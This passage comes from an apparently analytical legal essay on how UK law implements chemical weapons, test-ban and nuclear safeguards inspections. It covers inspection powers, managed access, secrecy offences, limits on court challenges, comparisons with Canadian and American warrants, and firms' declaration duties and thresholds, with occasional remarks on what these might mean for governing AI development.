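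Test-ban inspections cover much more ground and last much longer. The treaty's protocol allows an inspection area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, with no two points more than 50 kilometres apart. That is nearly two-thirds the size of Greater London, so one authorisation could affect thousands of occupiers. An area this large makes sense because monitoring stations can locate an underground explosion only approximately. The inspection can last 60 days, and the treaty's Executive Council can extend it by up to 70 more.

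The *Guide to CTBT National Implementation Measures* (2025), published by the CTBTO, the body preparing for the treaty, sets out the other deadlines. The inspection team has six days to reach the country. Once it lands, it must reach the inspection area within 36 hours and start work within 72. Inspectors can fly over the area and take samples, but they can enter a building only after making a credible case that they need to. Drilling for radioactive samples requires the Executive Council's approval. The state that requested the inspection may send up to three observers, if the inspected state accepts them.

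According to CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the treaty enters into force 180 days after the last required ratification. A minister would therefore have about six months to bring the 1998 Act into force before the government needed it.

Access under the Additional Protocol can be quicker than any of these. The IAEA's model text, which the British protocol largely follows, requires at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors who are already at a site for an inspection or a design check can ask to see another part of it with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Such short notice is easier to arrange when inspectors have a standing right to enter, because no minister has to sign a document first.

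### Inspections in Britain since 1997

The government publishes the number of OPCW inspections each year. The figures below are totals of the categories in the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

| Year | Inspections | Year | Inspections | Year | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 10 | 2007 | 10 | 2017 | 9 |
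| 1998 | 12 | 2008 | 7 | 2018 | 7 |
| 1999 | 9 | 2009 | 7 | 2019 | 9 |
| 2000 | 7 | 2010 | 10 | 2020 | 2 |
| 2001 | 5 | 2011 | 9 | 2021 | 6 |
| 2002 | 7 | 2012 | 12 | 2022 | 1 |
| 2003 | 6 | 2013 | 9 | 2023 | 6 |
| 2004 | 7 | 2014 | 8 | 2024 | 10 |
| 2005 | 8 | 2015 | 9 | 2025 | 5 |
| 2006 | 11 | 2016 | 9 | | |

The total is 227 inspections, or roughly eight a year. This may be slightly too low. The *Annual Report for 2018 on the operation of The Chemical Weapons Act* (2019), from BEIS, the business department then in charge, lists two 1997 inspections of old chemical weapons that later reports leave out. The pandemic probably contributed to the low figures for 2020 and 2022.

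The kinds of site inspected have changed. In the first four years, half of the inspections were at former chemical weapons factories. The OPCW first inspected a British producer of ordinary organic chemicals in 2003, and such plants have received nearly two-thirds of the inspections since 2015. These companies make nothing on the Convention's lists, but the OPCW inspects them because their equipment could also make toxic chemicals.

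In 2024 there were ten inspections, nine of them in industry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025). In 2025 there were five, three in industry and two at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. One team at Porton Down visited a small facility for the most dangerous chemicals, and another visited the store for old weapons. The OPCW took samples for analysis at one industrial plant in each year.

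The inspections are small. UKNA's guide describes a typical team of two to four inspectors, or up to six if they are taking samples. Their escorts, usually two civil servants and a technical adviser from Porton Down, meet them at the airport, check their passports and equipment, and take them to the plant. The inspectors are given a lockable room, which they seal whenever they leave it.

The annual reports for 2018, 2024 and 2025 describe first-class cooperation from the sites and no unresolved issues. This is good evidence that foreign inspectors can visit private companies regularly without much trouble. It is weaker evidence about the Act's more forceful provisions, such as the power to break open a gate, because those are not needed when a site cooperates.

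### Why no state has requested a challenge inspection

Gade (2013), who spent nearly a decade as an OPCW inspector, calls the challenge inspection the Convention's most significant feature in *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*. Yet no state has ever requested one, according to UKNA's guide, whose current version must date from 2023 or later because it names a department created that year.

The United States has publicly accused other parties, including Iran and Russia, of breaching the Convention, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaching it at the Guantanamo Bay naval base. None of these governments asked the OPCW to send a challenge team.

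The usual explanation is that a request is a public accusation, which is risky for the accuser. The accuser has to name a site, which may reveal how its spies found out about it. The accused state then has up to five days to clean up. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish and the accused can claim that the OPCW has cleared it. The accused might also retaliate by requesting an inspection of a sensitive laboratory in the accuser's country.

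Governments' fear of a veto seems a poor explanation for the chemical treaty's record. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection within 12 hours if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention, but that takes a three-quarters majority, which would be difficult to assemble against a serious request. The test-ban treaty is much stricter, since an inspection needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 council members.

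States also have less confrontational options. After the nerve agent attack in Salisbury in March 2018 and the related poisonings in Amesbury that summer, the British government blamed Russia but did not request a challenge inspection there. Instead, it invited the OPCW to Britain. BEIS records two technical assistance visits, in which the team took environmental and medical samples and confirmed the British findings about the chemical. Inviting the OPCW was sensible because the best evidence was in Wiltshire and the government controlled access to it. However, the visits could only identify the poison, not where it was made.

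The possibility of a challenge inspection may deter states from building secret factories, which would explain why none has taken place. This is hard to test, because there would also be no inspections if governments were too nervous to request them. The unresolved accusations suggest that such reluctance is at least part of the explanation. Some officials and analysts have warned that if states never use the procedure, potential cheats will stop taking it seriously.

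The United Kingdom and several other states have held practice challenge inspections with the OPCW. These exercises can test whether the escort reaches the site on time and whether the paperwork is in order, but not whether a minister would sign an authorisation for a site that the government badly wanted to keep closed.

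## Limits on entry: occupiers, trade secrets and the courts

The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gives occupiers modest rights. An occupier, or anyone acting for them, can ask to see the authorisation before and during the inspection, so they can check the inspectors' names and the boundaries of the specified area. The escort need not leave a copy or explain why the OPCW chose the site, so the target of a challenge inspection may not learn what the accusation is. American owners are entitled to more information, because the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the notice they receive to include appropriate evidence or reasons from the accusing state.

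The escort gives the occupier some protection, because its members know the treaty and can object if an inspector goes beyond what it allows. But they work for the government, whose main aim is to show other states that the United Kingdom is complying.

Under section 28, the Secretary of State may, but need not, reimburse expenditure connected with an inspection. This would cover staff overtime, but probably not profit lost while production stopped. Section 9 of the 1998 Act on nuclear tests gives the same power, but the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 does not. Section 8 of the 1996 Act is more generous. It lets some owners ask the High Court for compensation if the government destroys their property as a suspected weapon without serving notice on them.

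### Managed access

A company with secrets to protect will care more about managed access than about its expenses. OTA, a research office of the US Congress, concluded in 1993 that the Chemical Weapons Convention involved an unavoidable trade-off between giving inspectors enough information to verify compliance and protecting trade secrets from intrusive inspections. OTA thought companies could reduce the problem by preparing in advance.

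Part X of the Convention's verification annex, as given in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, sets out how access is negotiated in a challenge inspection. At the briefing before access, the government can point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The inspectors then draw up a plan and negotiate with the government over where they will go and what they will do there. They should start with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable, and they cannot keep material that turns out to be irrelevant.

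The annex suggests that staff can remove sensitive papers from an office, cover a machine, log off the computers and turn off displays of plant data. In exceptional cases, the government can limit the number of inspectors entering part of the site to one or two. If the inspectors remain suspicious of a covered machine, the government can lift part of the cover or let them look in from the doorway.

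A chemical inspector loses fairly little when the computers are logged off, because much of the evidence is in the pipes and vessels, but an AI inspector might have almost nothing left to examine.

Chemical samples need a different kind of protection, because a full analysis could reveal a company's formula. The government can restrict the analysis to checking for chemicals on the Convention's lists and the substances they break down into. This protects the formula, but a dangerous chemical that is not listed can go undetected. The nerve agent used in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a family of chemicals that was not listed until 2020, so a test restricted in this way could have missed it.

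Another technique, random selective access, lets inspectors choose a set number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all. Suppose a site has 20 similar storerooms and the inspectors can pick any five. If one room contains a hidden stock of nerve agent, they have a 25 per cent chance of choosing it. If the stock is spread across four rooms, their chance of finding at least some of it rises to 72 per cent. The technique is better at finding a large programme than a small one, and it works only if nobody moves the stock once the inspectors have chosen.

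Under managed access, the government must still answer the inspectors' question. It must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach, and it can't invoke national security or constitutional rights to conceal a breach. But the government decides how much to reveal, and inspectors who remain unconvinced can only say so in their report.

Article 7 of the Additional Protocol is shorter and does not list any techniques for managing access. Under the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement* (2024), the IAEA must agree managed access arrangements if the United Kingdom asks for them. These may protect commercial secrets, meet safety or security requirements, or prevent the spread of information useful to a would-be bomb-maker, but they must not stop the IAEA from resolving a question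 about whether the British declaration is correct and complete.

The government can tell the IAEA in its declaration where managed access may be necessary. This is useful when inspectors can give as little as two hours' notice, which would leave hardly any time to negotiate at the gate. At some locations, if the government cannot provide access, it can offer an alternative, such as letting inspectors take environmental samples next door. Hansard's *Nuclear Safety* records a minister, Stephen Timms, telling MPs in January 2004 that the IAEA could request access even to military nuclear facilities under the earlier protocol. Article 7 would then allow the government to manage that access.

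Section 5 of the 2000 Act makes these limits part of the right of entry itself. Inspectors' powers are subject to the protocol, including "any arrangements for managed access made under Article 7". The 1996 Act has much the same effect, because it gives OPCW inspectors only the rights they have under the annex. An inspector who uncovered a machine that the government was entitled to hide would be acting outside the authorisation.

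The company itself has no right to managed access under either treaty. It has to persuade the government to ask for it, and the government's interests may differ from the company's. A minister who wants to end an embarrassing inspection quickly might be willing to show the inspectors a machine the company would prefer to keep covered.

### Secrecy after the visit

Managed access cannot hide everything, so Parliament also made it a crime to disclose what inspectors and officials learn. Section 32 of the 1996 Act, as originally passed, covers information obtained under the Act or the Convention that relates to a particular business or activity. The information need not be a trade secret or have any commercial value. Disclosing it while the business continues carries a maximum sentence of two years in prison.

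This protects a secret process only while the company keeps trading. If the company closes, its creditors would have to rely on the general law of confidence, even though the formula may be the only thing left for them to sell.

Officials can disclose the information with the company's consent, or without it for purposes that include criminal investigations, import and export controls, public emergencies and national security. The widest exception covers anything done for the purposes of the Convention, so the government can send company information to the OPCW. Other states may then see some of it, because they can ask the OPCW for confidential information from declarations, according to a copy of the American regulations on CustomsMobile, a customs reference website. They must store it according to its classification as "restricted", "protected" or "highly protected".

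Ministers cannot use their annual report to Parliament to get round section 32, because the exception for disclosures made for the Act's purposes does not cover the report. A freedom of information request should not succeed either, since the Freedom of Information Act 2000 exempts information that another Act forbids officials to disclose. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information* contains a similar exemption for confidential business information.

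Section 6 of the 2000 Act is very similar and carries the same maximum sentence, but Parliament sensibly added an exception for information that is already lawfully public. Section 32 had no such exception in 1996, so a civil servant who repeated a fact from a company's own brochure could have committed an offence. The 2000 Act also allows disclosures of information held by the ONR if they comply with separate rules in the Energy Act 2013.

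The 1998 Act has no confidentiality offence. Inspectors looking for a nuclear test would have less interest in industrial processes, but they could still come across secrets in such a large inspection area.

Outside Scotland, a prosecution under section 32 needs the Secretary of State's consent. If the leak came from the minister's own department, the minister would be deciding whether to expose that department to a trial. The 2000 Act does not require ministerial consent.

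### If an inspector leaks a trade secret

Suppose an OPCW inspector learns a production method at a British plant and sells it to a competitor after returning to The Hague. The sale is probably not a crime under section 32, the confidentiality offence in the 1996 Act. British criminal law does not usually apply to acts abroad unless Parliament extends it, and the Act expressly extends the ban on chemical weapons but not this offence. If the inspector sold the method in Britain during the visit, section 32 would apply, but the inspector's immunity would prevent a trial unless the OPCW waived it.

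The inspector would also be breaking the OPCW's own rules. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that the Convention's confidentiality annex is as binding as its articles. Inspectors' contracts forbid unauthorised disclosure during their employment and for five years afterwards, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. Five years may be too short to protect a manufacturing process that a company hopes to use for decades. The OPCW can discipline the inspector, but under the annex it is not liable for its staff's breaches of confidentiality.

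The company's best remedy is probably to sue the competitor. An English court can order a business to stop using a secret if the business knew, or should have known, that the secret came from a breach of confidence. But the company would have to prove where the competitor got the method, and the competitor might be in a country whose courts are less helpful.

Under the U.S. Code, an American company that loses proprietary information through an OPCW inspector's actions can sue the United States for compensation, and the government may not plead sovereign immunity. The company must give a year's notice, during which the government tries to get redress by diplomatic and other means. In court, the company has to present a basic case that somebody took or revealed the information without authorisation. If it does, the government has to disprove the claim.

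This seems much fairer than the British position. The government agreed to admit the inspectors, and the whole country benefits from the treaty, so it's hard to see why one unlucky company should bear the loss. However, taxpayers may have to pay for a leak that the government could not prevent. Congress tried to recover the money through sanctions on the people and countries responsible. A proven leak can also bar the inspector from the United States, along with their spouse and young children, which seems harsh on the children.

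### No court challenge until the inspection ends

Under section 25 of the 1996 Act, a company that fears an inspection will leak its secrets cannot get a court to stop it. Until the inspection ends, no court can question the validity of the authorisation, and no one can bring proceedings that would, if successful, prevent, delay or otherwise affect the inspection. The UK Parliament repeated both rules in section 6 of the 1998 Act.

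The first rule is most obviously aimed at applications for an injunction, but it also affects defendants. If the police charge a manager with obstruction and the case comes to court while the inspectors are still on site, the manager cannot argue that the authorisation was invalid, and the case would presumably have to wait until they leave.

The rule protects any authorisation "purporting to be issued" under the section. This wording looks like a response to *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1969). An Act barred courts from questioning the commission's determinations, but the House of Lords allowed a challenge, reasoning that a decision based on a serious enough legal mistake was not really a determination. An authorisation with the same kind of mistake would still purport to be issued under the section, so the rule would seem to protect it.

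The bar on legal proceedings starts before the inspectors reach the site and usually lasts for days. A challenge inspection of an undeclared site could take about eight days from the team's arrival in the country, if both sides use all the time the treaty allows. A test-ban inspection could last 130 days, so a farmer who objected to inspectors on the land might wait more than four months for a hearing.

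The need for speed is the best argument for making occupiers wait until after an inspection to challenge it in court. A judge who hears an urgent application often has little evidence and may prefer to keep inspectors out until there is time for a proper hearing. That delay would give a guilty occupier's staff time to clean the pipes. If the inspection went ahead, an innocent occupier would lose some time and privacy, but a court could award damages later.

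That argument is weaker for trade secrets. A court cannot make an inspector forget a formula, and diplomatic immunity protects the inspector's notes, so the secret may already be lost by the time the company gets a hearing.

The bar also leaves a great deal to the minister's discretion. Suppose the police want to search a warehouse but don't have enough evidence for a warrant. A dishonest minister could draw the specified area of an inspection to include the warehouse. The occupier would have a strong case, but no judge could hear it until the search was over. Section 29 of the same Act requires a magistrate's warrant before an official can search premises for evidence of a crime, so Parliament thought independent approval mattered for those searches.

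The 1996 and 1998 Acts also make ministerial certificates conclusive on facts about whether a person was a member of the inspection team, a member of the escort or an observer, and whether a person is entitled to diplomatic privileges or immunities. A defendant accused of obstructing an inspector could not dispute a certificate stating that the visitor was an inspector. The European Court of Human Rights objected to conclusive certificates in *Tinnelly v United Kingdom* (1998). In that case, a minister had certified that the authorities refused a firm a contract on national security grounds, which prevented a proper hearing of the firm's claim that the real reason was religious discrimination.

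The certificates in the inspection Acts are much narrower. They settle whether Dr Smith belonged to the team, which is normally a simple matter of record, but not whether the authorisation was valid or whether Dr Smith stayed inside the specified area. A conclusive certificate would still be unfair if the record were wrong.

The 2000 Act also makes the ONR's certificate of an inspector's status conclusive, but it does not bar proceedings. A company could in principle ask a court to stop an IAEA inspection, but it would have difficulty finding someone to sue, because the inspectors have immunities and there is no ministerial authorisation to challenge. The company might apply for judicial review of the ONR's part in the visit, but with two hours' notice it would be unlikely to find a judge in time.

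### Human rights and judicial review

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the home and private life. The European Court of Human Rights applied it to a lawyer's office in *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), and held in *Société Colas Est v France* (2002) that it can also protect a company's own premises. In *Colas Est*, French officials investigating price-fixing had raided 56 companies on the same day in 1985 and seized thousands of documents. The court accepted that there was good reason for the raids but held that French law had too few safeguards against abuse. The officials had decided for themselves how many inspections to carry out and how extensive to make them. They had no judge's warrant, and no senior police officer was present.

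An inspection under the 1996 Act also takes place without a warrant, so a company could rely on *Colas Est*. But the government would have good replies. The authorisation names the inspectors and limits the area, and the annex limits what they can look for and how long they can stay. An escort accompanies them, and managed access gives some protection to sensitive material. In *Colas Est*, the court also said that states may have more freedom to interfere with business premises than with a person's home.

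In a later case, *Delta Pekárny v Czech Republic* (2014), competition officials had inspected a bakery company without a warrant. The court found a breach of Article 8 because no judge had approved the inspection beforehand and no court had properly reviewed the need for it afterwards. A full review afterwards might therefore make up for the lack of a warrant. Section 25 permits such a review, because the bar ends with the inspection.

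The bar would probably survive a legal challenge over a routine visit to a declared chemical plant. The outcome is less certain for a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, especially if somebody lives there, because section 25 does not exempt homes. Even if the company won, the Human Rights Act 1998 does not let a British court strike down an Act of Parliament. If the judges could not interpret section 25 in a way that respected Article 8, they could only declare the two incompatible and leave Parliament to decide how to respond.

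British courts also object to clauses that try to exclude them. In *Privacy International* (2019), the Supreme Court considered an Act whose wording barred courts from questioning decisions of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence agencies. The judges decided by four to three that the High Court could still correct the tribunal's legal errors. Lord Carnwath also suggested that courts might refuse to enforce any clause that completely excluded judicial review, though the result did not depend on this.

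Section 25 is easier to defend because it only delays the courts. When *Privacy International* returned to the High Court in 2021, the judges relied partly on the principle in *Entick* to hold that ministers could not issue general warrants for computer hacking under the Act in question. No court could have made that ruling if the clause had worked as the government wanted. Under section 25, a court could still make such a ruling after the inspectors had left.

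A company with a valuable secret could reply that, in its case, delaying review amounts to refusing review. That is a serious argument, but section 25 is worded so clearly that a judge would find it difficult to stop an inspection in progress without ignoring what Parliament wrote.

### Warrants in Canada and the United States

Canada and the United States let the occupier insist on a warrant. Under Canada's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act* (1995), inspectors need the consent of the person in control of the site or a warrant from a justice. The government can apply for a warrant without telling the occupier. It must show that the Act covers the place, that entry is necessary and that the occupier has refused or is likely to refuse. It does not have to show that anybody has broken the law. Inspectors can enter without a warrant if these conditions apply but the situation is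 too urgent to get one.

American owners can refuse consent "for any reason or no reason". The government then needs an administrative warrant to carry out a routine chemical inspection. It must provide evidence that the site was properly selected, but it doesn't need to suspect a crime. The judge must also check numerical limits. For example, a plant making chemicals on the Convention's third list can have only one routine inspection a year, and inspections of such plants can't take the national total above 20.

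For a challenge inspection, the American government needs a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, meaning a reasonable basis for believing that somebody has committed an offence.

The U.S. Code has separate rules for the Additional Protocol. A judge can issue a warrant if there is specific evidence that a report is wrong, or if the site was chosen using neutral criteria. When the IAEA requires access at two hours' notice or less, the government can proceed without consent or a warrant, as far as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches allow. If the government can't provide access to a location the IAEA has chosen, *Obtaining consent or warrants to conduct complementary access*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials ask a neighbour for access instead.

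| Inspection | If the occupier refuses | What a judge must find first |
|---|---|---|
| UK, chemical | Police can force entry | No judge involved |
| UK, Additional Protocol | Police can force entry | No judge involved |
| Canada, chemical | Warrant, unless too urgent | The Act covers the site and entry is necessary |
| US, routine chemical | Administrative warrant | The site was properly selected and the limits allow a visit |
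| US, challenge | Criminal search warrant | Probable cause |
| US, Additional Protocol | Administrative warrant, with an exception for very short notice | Specific evidence of a wrong report, or neutral selection |

The British approach is the fastest, but getting a Canadian warrant need not take much longer. In a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, the government has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to provide access, which should be enough time to find a justice. The warrant application can be secret and can come before any refusal, so it need not give the occupier extra warning. The delay would matter more at a declared site, where access can follow a three-hour briefing, and it would defeat the purpose of an IAEA visit at two hours' notice.

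A Canadian warrant also gives only modest protection. The justice cannot refuse it just because there is no evidence of wrongdoing, and can hear the application without the company present. But the justice is outside the government and would notice if the minister had picked a site that the treaty did not cover, which might be enough to deter a dishonest minister.

The American rule for challenge inspections gives occupiers much stronger protection, but it also makes an inspection much easier to block. Another state may suspect a site because of a satellite photograph or a secret informant, and be unwilling to show its evidence to an American judge. Without probable cause, the judge cannot issue a warrant and the inspectors cannot enter. The Convention lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account, but the state must still allow as much access as those rules permit and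 find another way to answer the accusation.

The President can also refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, even though the Convention gives states no right to refuse a challenge inspection. American companies are therefore better protected than British ones, but a country that suspects the United States of breaking the Convention has less reason to expect inspectors to get in.

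## Duties to declare, keep records and hold a licence

Inspectors can make little use of a right of entry if they do not know which building to enter or what to expect inside. If a chemical plant has declared that it used 12 tonnes of a chemical, inspectors on a routine visit can compare that figure with its purchase records and the contents of its tanks. Without a declaration, they would have no figure to check, and the OPCW might not even know that the plant exists.

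Private firms hold most of the facts that go into a declaration, so the UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 lets the Secretary of State make them identify themselves, answer questions and keep records. These powers are in sections 21 to 23, and officials need them in roughly the reverse order.

### Making firms identify themselves

Section 23 helps the government find firms it does not know about. The Secretary of State can make regulations that require people of a certain description to identify themselves. The description can cover only people on whom the minister is likely to want to serve a notice for information, so the power cannot be used to register every business that owns a common chemical such as bleach. The government must also publicise the regulations in a way that is likely to reach the people affected.

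The Convention has three lists of chemicals, called Schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other poisons with very few peaceful uses, and has its own licensing system. Schedule 2 chemicals have more industrial uses, and manufacturers often produce Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. The regulations cover Schedules 2 and 3, along with large-scale production of discrete organic chemicals, which include nearly every unlisted carbon compound. It is not always obvious which chemicals qualify as discrete organic chemicals, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) now includes a flowchart for deciding.

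At this stage, the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons (Notification) Regulations 1996* require only the firm's name and address, and the address of each plant site it operates. The firm must provide these by 15 January for activities in the previous year, and report any change in its details within 14 days. A firm that expects to exceed certain quantities of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical in the following year must also notify the government by 30 June. If it makes its plans later than that, it must give notice at least 45 days before it starts.

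Without the advance notice required by the 45-day rule, officials might not hear about production that began in January until the following January. An AI developer could start and finish training a model in that time, so this rule might be the more useful one to copy.

At first, firms that handled only small quantities of Schedule 2 chemicals did not have to report it. The UK Government's *Chemical Weapons (Notification) (Amendment) Regulations 2004* extended the duty to anyone who produces, imports or exports any quantity of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical, or who processes or consumes any quantity of a Schedule 2 chemical. Weak mixtures are exempt, with a limit of 1 per cent by weight for the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2 and 30 per cent for all other chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3. Without this exemption, an importer of face cream might have to report to the chemical weapons authority, because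 triethanolamine, a common ingredient of cosmetics, is on Schedule 3.

### Notices for information and records

Once officials know that a firm exists, they can serve a notice on it under section 22(1). They can serve one on anyone, suspected or not. The notice can require any information that the Secretary of State has reasonable cause to believe the government needs for the purposes of the Convention, in a set form and by a reasonable deadline. The information can concern events before the Act came into force, which was useful because Britain had to account for its old chemical weapons factories.

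Section 22(2) allows a second kind of notice, which requires a person to keep records that would make it easier to answer a later demand. A firm that has not received one has no duty under section 22 to keep any records, so officials have to serve the notice before the firm throws away records they may need.

Most firms encounter these powers as an online form. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* explains that firms register with the national authority's database, and the authority sends them the documents for each round of declarations. Sites with nothing to declare may still have to reply. The UK Government's (2025) instructions on Schedule 3 chemicals tell such a site to state categorically that it does not intend to exceed the threshold in the coming year. This requirement is clever because a manager who might have been willing to leave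 a form unreturned would have to lie deliberately instead, which is a more serious offence.

Section 21 lets the Secretary of State serve a notice on anyone he or she has grounds to suspect is committing or has committed an offence under the Act, requiring that person to give information that will help to establish whether this is so. The information need not relate to a declaration to the OPCW. The notice can go only to the suspect, not to others such as the suspect's supplier or accountant.

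A person who answers a section 21 notice honestly might incriminate themselves, and the Act as passed has no provision on whether prosecutors can use the answer at trial. Eight months after the Act was passed, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996) that a businessman's trial was unfair because the prosecution relied on answers he was legally obliged to give government inspectors. A court would probably restrict the use of section 21 answers for the same reason.

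### Nuclear information and duties of secrecy

Sections 2 and 3 of the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 serve a similar purpose for the Additional Protocol. The ONR, the nuclear regulator, can serve a notice on anyone requiring information that it has reasonable cause to believe the United Kingdom must report to the IAEA. These reports are separate from the accounts that operators keep of their nuclear material.

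Under the 2000 Act, anyone who receives a notice for information must also keep the records needed to comply with it, so the ONR does not have to serve another notice. Failing to keep the records is not an offence in itself. But if the person then fails to supply the information, the court must take the missing records into account when it decides whether there was a reasonable excuse. A firm that had destroyed its records would therefore find it hard to use their absence as an excuse.

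The 2000 Act also deals with duties of secrecy, which the notice powers in the 1996 Act do not mention. If a company makes parts for uranium enrichment centrifuges and has promised a customer not to reveal the design, a notice from the ONR overrides that promise. It would also override a ban on disclosure in another statute. Under the 1996 Act, a chemical company probably could not rely on a contract either, because a private agreement does not normally displace a duty that Parliament has imposed. A conflict with another statute would be harder to resolve, and the company might claim that it had a reasonable excuse for withholding the information.

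People can also give the ONR information without waiting for a notice, and no duty of secrecy prevents this if they have reasonable cause to believe that the United Kingdom needs the information for its reports under the protocol. An employee who thinks her firm is hiding relevant research could therefore tell the ONR, but section 2 would not protect her from dismissal, and she would have to rely on general whistleblowing law. The UK Government's explanatory note *Section 2* predicted that people would give most of the information voluntarily and that officials would rarely need formal notices.

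Section 2 also protects firms from one kind of open-ended request. Under Article 2.a.(ii) of the protocol, the IAEA can identify extra information about the operation of nuclear sites that would help its checks, but it receives this information only if the United Kingdom agrees to provide it. If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) serves a notice only for this purpose, the notice must set out the agreed terms, so the firm can check whether the questions go beyond what the government accepted. The ONR's guidelines for operators include instructions for most of the protocol's reporting requirements but none for this one, presumably because nobody can write a standard form for a request that the IAEA has not yet made.

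Section 3 of the 2000 Act is modelled on section 23 of the 1996 Act. The UK Government's *Nuclear Safeguards (Notification) Regulations 2004* list 15 activities that a firm must report, from making reactor control rods to building hot cells, the shielded rooms in which workers handle radioactive material by remote control. A firm need not send its details if the ONR has already sent it an accurate written copy of them, but it must report any later change within 14 days.

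The regulations also cover some private research on enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel and treating certain kinds of waste, if the work is relevant to a country without nuclear weapons. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*, the duty applies even to computer and paper-based studies that involve no nuclear material. This is a helpful precedent for AI because British law already makes some firms report research that leaves nothing physical for an inspector to sample.

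### Licences for Schedule 1 chemicals

Section 19 of the 1996 Act bans unlicensed Schedule 1 chemicals. Section 20 lets the Secretary of State grant licences on any terms he or she thinks fit, and later vary or revoke them by notice. Ministers made an order on licence appeals in 1996, but the department's guidance lists a 2013 order revoking it. A laboratory would now presumably have to seek judicial review to challenge a refusal.

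The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero requires licence applicants to explain which chemical they want, how much, why, where they will keep it and who will supply it. Officials visit the laboratory with experts from Porton Down to interview staff and discuss record-keeping. A police counter-terrorism adviser also reviews the security of the site and its staff. The licence limits how much the laboratory can hold at any one time. The laboratory must send the authority a copy of its records within 14 days of the licence's expiry.

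A licence is permission, so a laboratory that holds sarin without one commits an offence even if it openly discloses the sarin. A declaration is only a report, so a company that declares 500 tonnes of phosgene does not need approval under the 1996 Act if the phosgene is for a permitted purpose. A notice is the government's demand for information, and ignoring it without a reasonable excuse is an offence.

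The department requires licences for some chemicals that the Convention does not list by name. These include salts of listed chemicals, versions with the same atoms in a different spatial arrangement and, since 2020, ricin A chain, one of the two parts of the ricin molecule. This is sensible, since a slightly altered nerve agent may be just as deadly, but the legal basis is less certain. Section 19 covers only chemicals "listed in Schedule 1", and the Convention expressly includes salts in some entries but not in others. A defendant could argue that the Convention deliberately left salts out of those other entries.

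The Schedule had 12 entries when Parliament passed the Act and has since grown. The department's guidance now includes four more groups of toxic chemicals, numbered 13 to 16. Section 36 lets the Secretary of State update the Act by order when states amend the Convention.

### One plant and the Convention's thresholds

Suppose a dye works uses thiodiglycol, a solvent listed in Schedule 2 because weapon-makers can turn it into mustard gas. In the first year, the works uses 900 kilograms. It must report this to the national authority because the United Kingdom requires users to report any quantity. The authority adds this to other small users' figures and sends the OPCW a national total, known as aggregate national data. The OPCW does not carry out routine inspections at sites that contribute only to this total.

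In the second year, the works uses three tonnes. This is above the one-tonne threshold for declaring an individual site, so the OPCW learns about the works. In the third year, the works uses 12 tonnes, which is above the ten-tonne threshold for routine inspections. If the managers expected this, they should have filed an anticipated declaration before the year began. Inspectors may now visit, though not necessarily soon. They went to three Schedule 2 sites in Britain in 2024 and none in 2025.

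In the fourth year, the works goes back to 900 kilograms but must still make a declaration. The Convention's text, as reproduced by FAS, requires one from any site where a plant exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three calendar years. The same three-year rule applies to the inspection threshold, so a company can't avoid inspectors by making one large batch and stopping at the end of the year.

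The table gives the annual thresholds for each kind of chemical. A precursor is an ingredient of a toxic chemical.

| Chemicals | Report to the UK authority | Declare the site | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | Any quantity | Over 1 kg | Over 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | Any quantity | Over 100 kg | Over 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors, such as thiodiglycol | Any quantity | Over 1 tonne | Over 10 tonnes |
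| Schedule 3, such as phosgene | Any quantity | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | Over 30 tonnes | Over 30 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |
| Other discrete organic chemicals | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes | Over 200 tonnes |

The threshold for declaration is lower than the threshold for inspection, so the OPCW can watch sites that might soon grow large enough to inspect. But the Schedule 2 thresholds apply to each plant on a site separately. If the dye works had two plants that each used 900 kilograms, it could use 1.8 tonnes without having to declare the site. The rule for Schedule 3 is stricter, because a site must add together the production of all its plants.

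Schedule 1 chemicals have much lower limits. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine needs a British licence, but the government does not have to declare the laboratory to the OPCW. The country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals in total.

### How many organisations report

The national authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. In 2025 it issued Schedule 1 licences to 11 organisations, only two of which were allowed to produce the chemicals. The table shows how many organisations submitted declarations in selected years. Each declaration covers the previous year's activities.

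| Year | Schedule 1 | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Discrete organic chemicals | Aggregate national data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 | 9 | 14 | 153 | Not collected |
| 2004 | 2 | 11 | 12 | 142 | 281 |
| 2015 | 1 | 18 | 6 | 91 | 287 |
| 2025 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 66 | 253 |

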